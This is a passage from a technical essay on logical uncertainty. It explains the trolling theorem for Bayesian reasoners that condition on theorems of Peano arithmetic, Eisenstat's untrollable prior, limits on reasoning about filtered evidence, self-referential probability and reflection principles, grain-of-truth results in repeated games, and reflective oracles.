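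A program can check any numerical equation, so a better prior could give every true one probability 1 from the start, and conditioning on these theorems would then have no effect. It could also give probability 1 to many theorems that begin with "for all". But no computable prior can do this for enough theorems to avoid the problem.

### The trolling theorem

Suppose a program computes a propositionally coherent assignment P that gives every theorem of PA a positive probability. Let x be any sentence with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Then conditioning on some theorem of PA at least halves the odds of x, and conditioning on another at least doubles them. The proof is mainly due to Scott Garrabrant. Researchers call this kind of manipulation trolling, because someone who shows the reasoner only true theorems can still lead it to believe almost anything those theorems have not yet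 settled.

The proof first finds a theorem t that the reasoner considers doubtful given x, meaning that P(t given x) is at most 1/2. We assume for now that the program outputs exact fractions. We can then use it to sort any sentence s, answering "yes" if P(s given x) is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. This sorter always stops, so by recursive inseparability it must answer "no" for some theorem or "yes" for some refutable sentence c. In the first case, we take t to be that theorem. In the second, P(c given x) is above 1/2, so P(not-c given x) is below 1/2, and we can take t to be not-c, which is a theorem.

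Now the reasoner conditions on "x implies t", which is a theorem because t is. This rules out the worlds in which x is true and t is false. It rules out none of the worlds in which x is false, since a false statement implies anything. The weight on x therefore falls from P(x) to P(x and t), while the weight on not-x is unchanged:

new odds of x = P(x and t) / P(not-x) = P(t given x) × P(x) / P(not-x).

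Since P(t given x) is at most 1/2, the new odds of x are at most half the old ones. To at least double the odds of x, we apply the same argument to not-x, using a theorem of the form "not-x implies t".

A troll can find t without searching through proofs. It can build the program D from this sorter, as described earlier, and then the sentence G, "D, given its own text as input, outputs 1". If D outputs 1, the sorter returned "no" for the theorem G, so t is G. If D outputs 0, the sorter returned "yes" for a sentence PA refutes, so t is not-G. Finding t therefore takes little longer than calculating the reasoner's probability for G given x.

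The argument also works for a program that can only approximate P. The program calculates P(s given x) to within 1/6 and compares the result with 1/2, and the same reasoning then gives a theorem t for which P(t given x) is at most 2/3. Each step cuts the odds by at least a third instead of a half, so ten steps reduce a probability of 1/2 to less than 0.02, and eighteen steps reduce it at least as much as ten halvings of the odds.

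### Why more theorems do not help

After the reasoner conditions on a theorem, its new probability assignment is still computable and propositionally coherent, and still gives every theorem positive probability. The trolling theorem therefore applies again, with a new G. However many theorems the reasoner has conditioned on, there is always another that will halve the odds of x, unless the reasoner has become certain about x.

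Endless swings also require that the probability of x never reach 0 or 1. If P(t given x) is 0, conditioning on "x implies t" reduces the probability of x to 0, and no later theorem can raise it. The coin-toss reasoner avoids this for any undecidable x. Because PA cannot refute x, no finite collection of theorems can contradict it by truth tables alone, so the probability of x always stays above 0. The same is true of not-x. A prior without this property could become certain about a question that PA does not settle, which is little better than swinging endlessly.

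For priors that do have the property, a troll can start with a complete list of the theorems of PA and insert extra theorems between the entries. In each gap, it lowers the reasoner's probability for x below 0.001 and then raises it above 0.999. The reasoner eventually sees every theorem of PA, but its probability for x never converges.

### How the two obstacles combine

The observer who considered only coin biases of 1/3 and 2/3 kept switching between them because neither was correct. A version of the trolling argument proves that a reasoner that conditions on theorems also lacks a correct hypothesis.

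The worlds such a reasoner considers are all the ways of making sentences true or false that obey truth tables. Realizability would require positive weight on the completions of PA, which are the worlds where every theorem of PA is true. We can bound that weight using the sorter without x, which gives a theorem t₁ with P(t₁) at most 1/2. After the reasoner conditions on t₁, its new probabilities are also computable, so the same method gives a theorem t₂ with P(t₂ given t₁) at most 1/2, and so on. Multiplying these probabilities shows that P(t₁ and t₂ and ... and tₖ) is at most 1/2ᵏ.

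All of these theorems are true in every completion of PA, so the set of completions has weight at most 1/2ᵏ for every k, and therefore has weight 0. (If the program can only approximate P, the bound is (2/3)ᵏ, which also tends to 0.) This is much worse than under a coherent prior, which may give each completion weight 0 but gives the whole set weight 1.

This is what Demski and Garrabrant mean when they say the prior does not contain a single correct hypothesis. The conclusion also covers hypotheses that assign probabilities. If the prior were a mixture that gave weight 1/8 to some hypothesis coherent with PA, every finite collection of theorems would have a probability of at least 1/8, which contradicts the bound of 1/2ᵏ. This holds whether or not the hypothesis is computable.

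The same failure appears in the reasoner's log loss, which is at least one bit on each of t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on, so the total has no upper limit. If the reasoner had given positive weight to a correct hypothesis, the total would have been bounded.

These swings are consistent with a theorem of the mathematician Joseph Doob. It implies that if a reasoner learns the answers to a fixed list of questions one at a time, its probability for x converges with probability 1 according to its own prior. Convergence can still fail in any set of worlds to which the prior gives weight 0, and the worlds in which all the theorems of PA are true form such a set. A correct theorem prover therefore shows the reasoner an endless run of true theorems to which its prior gave probability 0.

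Inseparability therefore forces the total weight of the completions to 0, and without that weight, Bayesian convergence theorems do not apply to a reasoner that learns mathematics. This does not prove that every such reasoner's beliefs diverge. A prior spread evenly over a coin's possible biases also gives the true bias weight 0, but it still converges on the true bias because it gives positive weight to biases close to it. The reasoner's prior likewise gives positive weight to worlds that agree with the first million theorems of PA, but those worlds can still disagree about x or the next theorem, and a troll can exploit this.

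### Conditioning on the existence of a proof

Conditioning on the theorem itself may be a mistake. Strictly speaking, someone who sees a proof of t learns that t has a proof. A reasoner could instead start with beliefs about what PA proves, and condition on "PA proves t" when it finds a proof.

Demski developed this proposal using GLS, a logic that describes how provability behaves. One of its principles is that anything PA proves is true, which PA cannot prove about itself in general. A program can decide what follows in GLS, so a computable prior can respect all its rules. The proposal was meant to produce a reasoner that responds to proofs in ways its earlier self would endorse, since all its updates would follow its original conditional probabilities.

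Trolling still works, with a small change to the argument. Let C be the sentence "PA does not refute x". There is a theorem y such that, given C, the reasoner gives "PA proves that x implies y" a probability of at most 1/2. To find y, we sort each sentence s by whether "PA proves that x implies s" has a probability above 1/2 given C. The sorter must answer "no" for some theorem or "yes" for some refutable sentence. If it answers "no" for a theorem, we take that theorem as y. If it answers "yes" for a refutable sentence c, we take the theorem not-c as y. If PA proved both that x implies c and that x implies not-c, it would refute x, which C rules out. Since "PA proves that x implies c" has a probability above 1/2 given C, "PA proves that x implies not-c" must have a probability below 1/2.

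The reasoner now conditions on "PA proves that x implies y". C is false in the worlds where PA refutes x. All of those worlds remain, because in them PA proves that x implies anything. At least half the weight on C disappears, so the odds of C fall by at least half. x implies C by the GLS principle that PA proves only truths, so the probability of x can't be higher than that of C. The troll can therefore make the probability of x as low as it likes by repeating this step enough times.

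This method can lower the probability of x only if the reasoner thinks PA might refute x, and can raise it only if the reasoner thinks PA might prove x. If the reasoner is sure that PA can do neither, a troll can't use this method to manipulate x. But for some sentences, the reasoner must always give positive probability to both a proof and a refutation. Otherwise a program could wait until the reasoner had ruled out one or the other for each sentence, and use this to separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no program can do. (This assumes that the program can recognise when a probability is exactly 0.) Conditioning on provability therefore reduces the number of sentences a troll can manipulate, but some always remain.

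### Can the reasoner wait for a proof?

A defender could say that only beliefs about undecidable sentences oscillate forever. If x is a theorem, the reasoner will eventually see a proof and assign x probability 1 from then on. Unstable beliefs about questions that no proof will ever answer may do no practical harm.

The trolling theorem applies even when x is decidable. Let x be "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is odd", and suppose the reasoner starts at 1/2. PA decides x, but nobody will ever compute the digit. Ten well-chosen theorems can reduce the probability of x to less than 1/1000 even if the digit is odd, and ten others can raise it above 0.999 even if the digit is even. The reasoner will then accept very bad bets on the digit for as long as it exists.

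An eventual proof helps as little here as it did for the program that answered 0.99 until it had calculated a digit. A theory of logical uncertainty was supposed to provide reasonable beliefs before the proof arrives, and trolling makes those beliefs unreasonable.

### Does trolling need a troll?

A fairer objection is that ordinary mathematics has no troll choosing which proofs to present in order to mislead the reasoner. A program that searches through proofs in order of length doesn't select them for their effect on the reasoner's beliefs. If every theorem that lowers the probability of x is soon followed by one that raises it by about as much, the probability may fail to converge but stay within a narrow range. Demski and Garrabrant say without qualification that the reasoner's beliefs oscillate wildly as it conditions on more mathematical truths, but the theorem shows only that some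 orders of proof cause such swings.

One might also hope for a prior that nobody could manipulate without more computing power than the reasoner uses. The proof does not rule this out, because working out whether G is true takes slightly longer than calculating the reasoner's probability for it. With such a prior, the reasoner could protect itself by spending more time on its probabilities than on its search for proofs. But this is only a hope, and the coin-toss reasoner's prior can be manipulated with even the simplest theorems.

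A reasoner can also mislead itself through its choice of which theorems to prove. Conditioning on "x implies y" never raises the probability of x, because it removes only worlds in which x is true. Sometimes the drop is reasonable. For example, someone may well become less confident in the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory, after learning that it implies one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. But mathematicians interested in a conjecture often spend years deriving its consequences, and much less time deriving those of its negation. A reasoner that did the same could lose confidence in the conjecture merely because it had chosen to study it.

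A later proof of y can reverse the drop in x's probability. If the coin-toss reasoner sees a proof of "1 + 1 = 2" after learning that Goldbach's conjecture implies it, two equally likely combinations of truth values remain, and the probability of the conjecture returns to 1/2. The troll succeeds by proving "x implies t" while withholding any proof of t. Someone who works out the consequences of an open conjecture often has a similar effect unintentionally, because many of those consequences are unproved.

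So the order of proofs matters, and a reasoner that chooses what to prove next would need a rule for choosing well, which conditioning does not supply. Bayesian learning from coin tosses does not have this problem because the observer does not choose which tosses to see.

### Evidence about who chose the theorem

The coin-toss reasoner also ignores part of its evidence. When somebody shows it "x implies t", it conditions on the statement being true but not on the person's choice to show it. A good Bayesian conditions on everything it learns, including how it got the evidence. For example, somebody who sees ten red balls from a pit of coloured balls should draw a different conclusion if the balls came out at random than if a friend was picking out red ones.

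This can make a large difference. Suppose the reasoner treats each of 100 sentences, t₁ to t₁₀₀, as a coin toss independent of x. It knows that a source will choose at random among the true statements of the form "x implies tₙ", and the source shows it "x implies t₇".

If x is false, all 100 implications are true, so the chance of seeing this one was 1/100. If x is true, only about 50 of them are true. The chance that "x implies t₇" is among these is 1/2, and the source then picks it with a chance of about 1/50, so the chance of seeing it was again about 1/100. The reasoner was almost equally likely to see this theorem whether x is true or false, so the odds of x should hardly change, whereas conditioning on the implication alone would halve them.

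Conditioning on "PA proves that x implies t₇" would not correct this error, because it also leaves out how the source chose the theorem. The reasoner needs hypotheses about the source and must condition on what the source did. The trolling proofs do not cover such a reasoner, because they assume that the reasoner's only new evidence is the theorem or the fact that PA proves it. Sam Eisenstat's prior uses this gap.

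## Can modelling the source of the proofs repair Bayesian updating?

*All Mathematicians are Trollable*, which presented the trolling theorem, reported a suggestion to model how a troll selects its proofs, but offered no good way to do it. Eisenstat found one, and Demski published it in 2018 in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. The reasoner treats the sequence of draws in the truth-table version of Demski's lottery as the order in which some source announces truths.

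### A lottery of announcements

Every sentence s gets a positive weight μ(s), and the weights sum to 1. For example, shorter sentences might get more weight. In the reasoner's model, the source draws sentences at random forever, according to these weights, and announces each one that is propositionally consistent with everything announced so far. The probability of s is the chance that the source ever announces it.

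When the reasoner receives a proof of s as the nth announcement, it conditions on "the nth announcement is s". In effect, it puts s in the nth place and imagines the lottery continuing from there.

The reasoner is certain that either s or not-s will eventually be announced, because at least one of them is always consistent with the list so far and so has a fixed minimum chance on each draw. That minimum also makes the prior computable. If μ(s) and μ(not-s) are both at least 0.01, the chance that neither is announced in the first 500 draws is below 1%. A program can therefore find the probability of s to within about 1% by working through the likely ways those 500 draws could go. This method fails for Demski's original lottery, because no program can complete its consistency check.

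### One theorem as two kinds of evidence

Let g be Goldbach's conjecture and e the equation 1 + 1 = 2. Suppose g, not-g, e and not-e have equal weights, and all other sentences have negligible weight. The source now outputs "g implies e".

Each of the four sentences is equally likely to come up next. If g comes up, the conjecture is true in the reasoner's model. If not-g or not-e comes up, the conjecture is false. If e comes up, the implication no longer affects g, so g is as likely as not-g. The probability of g is therefore 1/4 + 1/8, or 3/8.

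If the reasoner conditioned on "g implies e" but not on its place in the sequence, it would get 1/3, as the coin-toss reasoner does. Eisenstat's prior is computable and propositionally coherent, and it gives every theorem a positive probability. A troll could therefore manipulate anyone who used it this way, and only conditioning on the announcement prevents that.

The difference grows if the equation is obscure. Suppose e and not-e each have a ninth of the weight of g. The probability of g after the announcement is then 9/20 + 1/40, or 0.475, while conditioning on the bare implication still gives 1/3. The reasoner expects to hear about g directly, probably long before it hears about e, so learning of a link between the two hardly changes the probability it gives g.

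### Bounds that hold in any order

Suppose the announcements so far have not decided s by truth tables. The source might announce s next, and the chance of this is μ(s) divided by the total weight of the sentences that are still consistent. That total is at most 1, so the chance is at least μ(s). The same argument applies to not-s, which gives

μ(s) ≤ P(s) ≤ 1 − μ(not-s).

If μ(g) is 0.01 and μ(not-g) is 0.005, Eisenstat's reasoner keeps its probability for Goldbach's conjecture between 0.01 and 0.995 until an announcement decides the conjecture. By contrast, ten well-chosen theorems lowered the coin-toss reasoner's probability to 1/1025, and twenty would lower it below one in a million. Eisenstat's bounds hold even if a troll chooses the proofs, because the real source doesn't have to resemble the lottery.

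### Why the beliefs settle down

The bounds alone would allow a probability to swing between 0.01 and 0.995 forever. *An Untrollable Mathematician* proves that this doesn't happen, even for a sentence x that the announcements never decide.

Suppose μ(x) and μ(not-x) are both at least 0.01. We choose a finite collection F of sentences that includes x and not-x, such that the sentences outside F have a total weight below 0.0001. As the reasoner imagines the lottery continuing, x is at least 100 times as likely to come up on any draw as all the sentences outside F together, unless earlier draws have already ruled x out. So there is less than a 1% chance that a sentence outside F comes up before the lottery settles x.

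While the draws stay inside F, past announcements matter only through which combinations of truth values they allow for the sentences in F. There are finitely many combinations, so after some stage the real announcements never rule out another. From then on, a new theorem can change the probability of x by at most one percentage point. A larger F makes this bound as small as we like, so the probability converges.

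The order of the proofs affects only how long this takes. Two reasoners with the same weights who see all the theorems of PA in different orders end up with the same probabilities, because the theorems eventually rule out the same combinations. These probabilities are coherent with PA, because each theorem gets probability 1 when the source outputs it, and if PA proves that A and B are incompatible, "not both A and B" is one of the theorems. The reasoner's beliefs therefore converge to a distribution over completions of PA.

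This does not contradict the theorem that no computable assignment is coherent with PA. The reasoner's probabilities at any stage are computable, but they are not coherent with PA, and the probability they give to their own version of the sentence G is off by at least 1/4. The final probabilities are coherent but only limit-computable. The proof shows that there is a stage after which x hardly moves, but nobody can tell when that stage has come, because the next theorem might rule out one more combination.

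The convergence doesn't come from realizability either, because the reasoner has no correct hypothesis about mathematics. The earlier argument that the completions of PA have total weight 0 applies to every computable, propositionally coherent prior, including this one.

The reasoner has no correct hypothesis about the source and never notices. If x is undecidable in PA, a source that announces only theorems of PA will never announce x or not-x. Suppose the reasoner's weights for x and not-x add up to 0.01. It then assigns a probability of less than 1 in 20,000 to seeing neither in 1,000 announcements. After such a run it still expects one of them to turn up soon, because nothing it observes can change the weights.

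### Most sentences have almost no protection

The weights sum to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a weight of 0.01 or more, and only finitely many can reach any given positive threshold. If a sentence with a 40-bit description has a weight of 2⁻⁴⁰, the lower bound on its probability is about one in a trillion, which is hardly a constraint.

A troll can exploit this. Take a sentence s of very low weight and twenty true equations of much higher weight, none of which the source has announced. Suppose each equation has the same weight as its negation, and s has the same weight as not-s. The troll proves that s implies each of the first ten equations. The reasoner expects to hear about the equations long before it hears about s, and it gives only a 1/1024 chance that all ten are true. Even if they are, s is no more likely than not-s, so the probability of s falls to about 1/2048, which is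 lower than the coin-toss reasoner would assign.

The troll then proves the ten equations, and the probability of s returns to 1/2. Next it proves that not-s implies each of the other ten, and the probability rises to about 2047/2048. The troll will eventually run out of sentences with enough weight to do this, so the swings must die away. For a sentence with a tiny weight, the swings could last far longer than any reasoner will exist.

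Giving most of the weight to a few hundred important conjectures could protect them from the troll. But arithmetic also contains infinite families of sentences that differ only in a number, such as the claims, for each n, that the nth digit of π is 7. It would be strange to protect only the first hundred sentences in such a family.

### Why the reasoner learns no patterns

The model of the source is also too simple for the reasoner to learn much mathematics. The reasoner's probabilities depend only on what the announcements imply by truth tables. Suppose the source announces, for each of the first thousand digits of π, whether it is a 7. About a tenth of them are, but this doesn't move the reasoner's probability that the next digit is a 7 towards 1/10, because truth tables don't connect one digit with another.

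This reasoner also does not become more confident in a general law because of its correct predictions, however many it makes. Suppose the source announces that a law L implies some fact A, which makes L less likely, and then announces A. Since A implies "L implies A" by truth tables, the reasoner ends up where it would have been if it had heard only A. Similarly, if the source has already announced the oddity in Mercury's orbit, the news that Einstein's theory implies it changes nothing. The reasoner can become sure of a law only if the source announces the law or something that implies it by truth tables.

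Appel (2018) tried to remove this limitation in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*. In Eisenstat's lottery, truth-table consistency is the only constraint on the list. Appel's version also draws constraints at random, each of which is a program that reads a list of sentences and accepts or rejects it within a time limit. For example, one program might reject any list that contains both "program t outputs s" and not-s. A reasoner that has seen this constraint hold many times could learn to trust t, and would then believe t's next output without waiting for a proof.

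In each round, the lottery draws a new program and adds it to a pool if it accepts the list so far. The lottery then draws a sentence s and tests every program in the pool on the list with s added and on the list with not-s added. It discards any program that runs out of time or rejects both. If some of the remaining programs accept only s and others accept only not-s, the lottery chooses between the two sides at random according to their total weight and removes the losing programs from the pool. Once the reasoner conditions on real theorems, a constraint that those theorems always obey never loses, and the programs that compete with it are removed one by one.

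Appel gave informal arguments for these properties, but soon found a gap in them. A program that looks only for simple contradictions can accept a list that contains a, b, c and d, as well as "a and b imply not-s" and "c and d imply s". It must then reject both s and not-s, so the lottery discards it. The reasoner can foresee this kind of failure, and becomes nearly certain that the constraint will eventually stop holding, even though it has held for every theorem so far. Appel suggested letting the lottery halt at such points and rescaling the probabilities of the runs that don't halt. Appel reported that the result would still be computable, but the page does not include the promised proof.

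### A listener with a richer model

The salesman in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* says only true things but not everything he knows. The standard Bayesian advice is to condition on his choice of what to say. Demski, in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020), argues that no computable reasoner can follow this advice in full generality, and labels the result a theorem or conjecture.

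The setting is a listener who hears an endless series of remarks from a speaker and has beliefs about both the remarks and their subject matter. The result says that the listener cannot meet all four of these conditions:

- **A rich hypothesis space.** For any set of statements that a program can list, the listener gives some positive probability to the speaker listing exactly that set.
- **Belief in the speaker's honesty.** For any statement X and time t, the probability of X given "the speaker claims X at time t" is 1, provided the claim itself has positive probability.
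- **Minimally consistent beliefs.** The probabilities of X and not-X sum to at most 1.
- **Computable beliefs.** A program can calculate the listener's probabilities to any accuracy.

None of these conditions looks excessive. Minimal consistency is much weaker than propositional coherence, since it concerns only a statement and its negation. Richness doesn't require the listener to keep up with a faster speaker, because the speaker can fill the time with trivial remarks while working out the next theorem, which makes each remark easy to predict.

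The proof uses a speaker who lists the theorems of PA. By richness, the listener gives positive probability to some hypothesis H that the speaker will list exactly these theorems in a particular order. If the speaker's remarks keep matching H, hypotheses that predict anything else lose weight, and only those that predict the same infinite list keep their weight forever. After finitely many remarks, the listener must therefore be at least 90% sure that the speaker will list all the theorems of PA and nothing else.

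On H, the speaker claims each theorem T at some definite time, so even before the speaker reaches T, the listener gives that claim a probability of at least 0.9. The speaker is assumed to be honest, so T is true whenever the speaker claims it, and T also gets at least 0.9. If PA refutes a sentence c, then not-c is a theorem and gets at least 0.9, which leaves at most 0.1 for c. These probabilities are therefore uncomputable, because a program that calculated them could separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no program can do.

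Eisenstat's reasoner avoids the obstacle because it lacks a rich hypothesis space. It meets the other three conditions, but it assigns probability 0 to each particular infinite sequence of announcements. It can never become confident that the announcements come from a theorem prover for PA, so it never has to believe all of PA's theorems at once.

### Should honesty or richness go?

A small amount of doubt about the speaker does not prevent the contradiction. Suppose the listener gives each new claim only a 60% chance of being true, whatever it has heard before. Once it is 90% sure of H, it gives every theorem a probability of at least 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and every refutable sentence at most 0.46, so a program can still tell them apart. Doubt could prevent the contradiction only if the listener's trust fell to about 1/2 or less for some claims, perhaps the later or more complicated ones. That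 much doubt may be sensible towards an unreliable speaker, but it is a poor attitude for a reasoner to take towards its own proof checker.

In the comments on the post, one reader asked why the listener couldn't be mistaken about what the theorems are. It might be confident in H and yet expect the speaker to claim not-T instead of T. Demski replied that the laws of probability rule this out. If H implies that the speaker will claim T, the listener must already give that claim probability 1 conditional on H, even if it would need a million years to work out the implication.

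The reader then argued that the problem came from assuming that the listener already believes, of everything the speaker will ever say, that the speaker will eventually say it, and that the speaker's honesty was irrelevant. No computable listener can do that with a theorem prover, honest or not. Another participant thought the problem came from combining the two conditions. On this view, the listener might have an exact model of the speaker but be unable to extract its predictions, and whether this counts as believing the model depends on what "belief" means.

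The first reader is right about beliefs of the form "the speaker will eventually claim s". If the listener is 90% sure of H, it must give these a probability of at least 0.9 when s is a theorem and at most 0.1 when s is refutable, so no program can calculate them. This argument doesn't depend on honesty. But a computable listener can avoid such beliefs by considering only what the speaker will say at each particular time, and those probabilities may all be easy to calculate. It still needs a belief about s itself, because it wants to learn about mathematics. Honesty matters here because it makes the probability of s at least as high as the probability that the speaker will claim s at any given future time.

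Demski conceded that, as a research contribution, the result would be better framed as an answer to whether Eisenstat's prior can be modified to learn more. It can, but only up to a point. A computable Bayesian that trusts its proofs can't also be open to every pattern a program could produce in them, unless it drops the requirement that each hypothesis assign a probability to everything.

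## Can a reasoner's hypotheses include the reasoner itself?

Both obstacles become more severe when a reasoner has to think about its own beliefs or about other reasoners who are trying to predict it. A reasoner with coherent probabilities makes no mistakes about what PA proves, but it cannot know its own probabilities exactly. Reasoners who learn about each other by conditioning tend to fall outside each other's priors. Each problem has a partial solution that leaves certain borderline cases open.

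### A sentence about its own probability

To describe a reasoner's beliefs about its own beliefs, we add a symbol Pr to the language of arithmetic, where Pr(A) stands for the reasoner's probability of A. The reasoner's actual assignment is still P, which we assume is coherent with PA in the larger language. Coherence alone does not force P and Pr to match, so a coherent reasoner could give A probability 1 and also be certain that Pr(A) is 0.

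Exact self-knowledge would rule this out. A reasoner with exact self-knowledge would be certain that Pr(A) is below a rational number q whenever P(A) is below q, and certain that Pr(A) is at least q whenever P(A) is at least q.

No coherent reasoner can have this knowledge. Gödel's method for constructing self-referential sentences gives a sentence Q that PA proves equivalent to "Pr(Q) is below 1/2". If P(Q) is below 1/2, the reasoner is certain that Pr(Q) is below 1/2 and therefore certain of Q, so P(Q) is 1, which is a contradiction. If P(Q) is at least 1/2, the reasoner is certain that Pr(Q) is not below 1/2, so P(Q) is 0, which is also a contradiction.

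This is the liar paradox behind Tarski's theorem, with "has a probability below 1/2" in place of "is not true". One standard response is to discuss the truth of a language's sentences only in a richer language. Another is to let some sentences be neither true nor false. *How to express self-referential probability* applies the second idea to probabilities by extending Saul Kripke's theory of truth, so for some sentences the theory may determine only that the probability is between 0 and 1. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) objects to the original version of that idea because it sets no limit on how many sentences remain undefined.

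### Self-knowledge with a tiny error

The draft was by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, and its title was *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. It proposes a weaker requirement, called the reflection principle. For every sentence A and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < Pr(A) < b") = 1.

*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains how this avoids the contradiction. If P(Q) were 0.4, the reasoner would be certain that Pr(Q) is between 0.3 and 0.49, and therefore certain of Q, so P(Q) would be 1. If P(Q) were 0.6, the reasoner would be certain that Q is false. So P(Q) must be exactly 1/2. Under the principle, the reasoner is then certain that Pr(Q) is between 0.499 and 0.501, and likewise for every narrower range around 1/2. But it still assigns probability 1/2 to Pr(Q) being below 1/2,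 as the equivalence with Q requires.

This breaks the Gaifman condition. For every n, the reasoner is certain that Pr(Q) is at least 1/2 − 1/n. Yet it gives probability 1/2 to Pr(Q) being below 1/2, and any number below 1/2 is below 1/2 − 1/n for some n. As with the earlier doubt about whether PA is consistent, the reasoner places this probability on structures with non-standard numbers, where Pr(Q) can be below 1/2 by less than 1/n for every ordinary n. A reasoner that considered only structures with the ordinary numbers could not satisfy the reflection principle.

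### Why such an assignment exists

To prove existence, we look for an assignment that describes itself correctly. We start with any coherent candidate and list every true statement about it of the form "a < Pr(A) < b". Some coherent assignments give probability 1 to every statement on the list. For example, we can take a structure in which the axioms hold, interpret Pr there as the candidate, and put all the probability on that structure. The candidate satisfies the reflection principle if it gives probability 1 to every statement on its own list.

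A graph for the sentence Q shows why this is possible. The horizontal axis is the candidate's probability for Q, and the vertical axis is a describer's. If the candidate's probability is below 1/2, its describers are certain of Q, so the height is 1. If it is above 1/2, the height is 0. At exactly 1/2, the describers know only that the candidate's probability is extremely close to 1/2, so the height can be anything from 0 to 1. These heights form a vertical line that crosses the diagonal at 1/2, where a candidate and its describer can agree. With exact self-knowledge, only the lowest point of that line would remain, and the graph would jump across the diagonal without touching it.

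Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends this argument to all sentences at once. It requires, among other things, that any mixture of two describers is also a describer, which is true because both are certain of the same list. It also requires that limits preserve the relation between candidates and describers. This second condition depends on the strict inequalities. If a candidate's value for A is strictly between a and b, so are the values of all sufficiently similar candidates, and their describers are already certain that Pr(A) is in that range.

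### What the reflection principle costs

A reasoner that satisfies the principle can still be certain of a falsehood about itself. Let R be a sentence equivalent to "Pr(R) is below 1". If P(R) were below 1, the reasoner would be certain of this and therefore of R, which is a contradiction. So P(R) is 1, and the reasoner is certain that Pr(R) is below 1. It is also certain that Pr(R) is above any given fraction less than 1, so the error is smaller than any positive real number.

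The reasoner also can't be certain that it satisfies the principle, at least if it is certain that it gives equivalent sentences the same probability. It is certain that Pr(R) is below 1. If it were also certain that it satisfies the principle, it would be certain that it gives probability 1 to "Pr(R) is below 1". This sentence is equivalent to R, so the reasoner would also be certain that Pr(R) is 1.

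*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) proves a similar result about a simpler rule, which says that if a sentence has probability 1, then the claim that it has probability 1 also has probability 1. Adding this rule as an axiom makes even a minimal theory of probability inconsistent, if everything the theory proves must get probability 1. A reasoner might still follow the rule, but a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove that it does.

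The assignment is coherent with PA, so no program can compute it. A limit-computable one should exist, because a program can detect any violation of coherence or of the reflection principle from finitely many approximate values and keep revising its guesses to avoid the violations it finds. But its early guesses could be arbitrary. Logical inductors later achieved approximate self-knowledge with a computable algorithm.

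### Players who fall outside each other's priors

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied infinitely repeated games in which each player has a prior over the others' strategies, conditions it on the moves it sees, and chooses moves to maximise its own expected payoff. A prior has a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the strategies the other players actually use.

Kalai and Lehrer proved that such players eventually come close to an approximate Nash equilibrium, as Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) recount in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. A Nash equilibrium is exact if no player could do better by switching strategy while the others kept theirs, and approximate if any such gain would be small.

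It is hard to find a set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set, but small examples exist. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the game repeats forever, and each player expects the other to cooperate until some particular round or until somebody defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. After the first defection, the best response is to defect forever. Before it, a player only has to choose when to defect first, if ever. So the best response is another strategy of the same kind, and both players have a grain of truth.

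Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that if we add tit-for-tat to this set of strategies, the best response may no longer be in the set. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. A player who suspects that it faces tit-for-tat may want to cooperate again after a defection, which none of the original strategies ever does.

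The set of all computable strategies also fails, as we can show with matching pennies. In each round, two players choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose the second player's prior gives positive probability to every computable strategy. It cares only about the current round, so it plays the opposite of the move it considers more likely from the first player, and breaks ties by a fixed rule.

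If the second player's strategy were computable, the first player could use Putnam's construction to build a computable strategy that matches every move. The second player's prior would include that strategy, so the second player would eventually predict each move and choose the opposite one. This contradicts the assumption that the first player matches every move. The second player's strategy therefore can't be computable, so a similar Bayesian opponent would not have it in its prior.

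Giving both players a device that solves the halting problem would not help. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) note in *Reflective Oracles* that such a device lets a player predict ordinary programs but not, in general, other programs that use the device.

### Two impossibility results

John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that the problem is not specific to computable strategies. His results cover many repeated games, including matching pennies. In Wyeth and colleagues' summary, no set of strategies for such a game can satisfy all of these conditions:

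- The players learn to predict each other.
- The set is unaffected by simple changes to its strategies, such as swapping the names of the moves.
- For every randomised strategy in the set, there is a deterministic one that makes only moves to which the randomised strategy gives more than some fixed probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best response in the set.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young found another problem in 2001. In matching pennies, a rational player randomises only if it expects exactly the same payoff from heads and tails. If we add a small random number from a continuous distribution to each payoff, an exact tie has probability 0, so the players don't randomise. But if they learned to predict each other's moves, one of them would be losing when it could win by switching. So with probability 1 the players fail to learn to predict each other, and their play doesn't converge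 to a Nash equilibrium.

### An oracle that may answer at random

In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions for a program, including questions that no program could answer by itself. Fallenstein and colleagues introduced a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that can use the same oracle. A query consists of a program M, which may toss coins, and a rational number p. The question is whether M outputs 1 with a probability above p. The answering rule, in the version that allows for programs that never stop, is as follows:

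- If M outputs 1 with a probability above p, the oracle answers "yes".
- If M outputs 0 with a probability above 1 − p, the oracle answers "no".
- Otherwise, the oracle can give either answer, or choose between them at random with any probabilities.

If M always stops and outputs 0 or 1, the last case arises only when the probability of a 1 is exactly p.

This freedom prevents the liar paradox. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with a probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If "yes" is more likely, the program outputs 1 with a probability below 1/2, so the oracle should always answer "no". If "no" is more likely, the oracle should always answer "yes". The oracle is therefore consistent only if it gives each answer half the time. Its random choice at 1/2 has the same role as the reasoner's uncertainty about Q. Fallenstein and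 colleagues also use a version of Kakutani's theorem to prove that reflective oracles exist.

Matching pennies works in a similar way. Each player considers a program that outputs 1 with probability

(expected payoff of heads − expected payoff of tails + 1) / 2.

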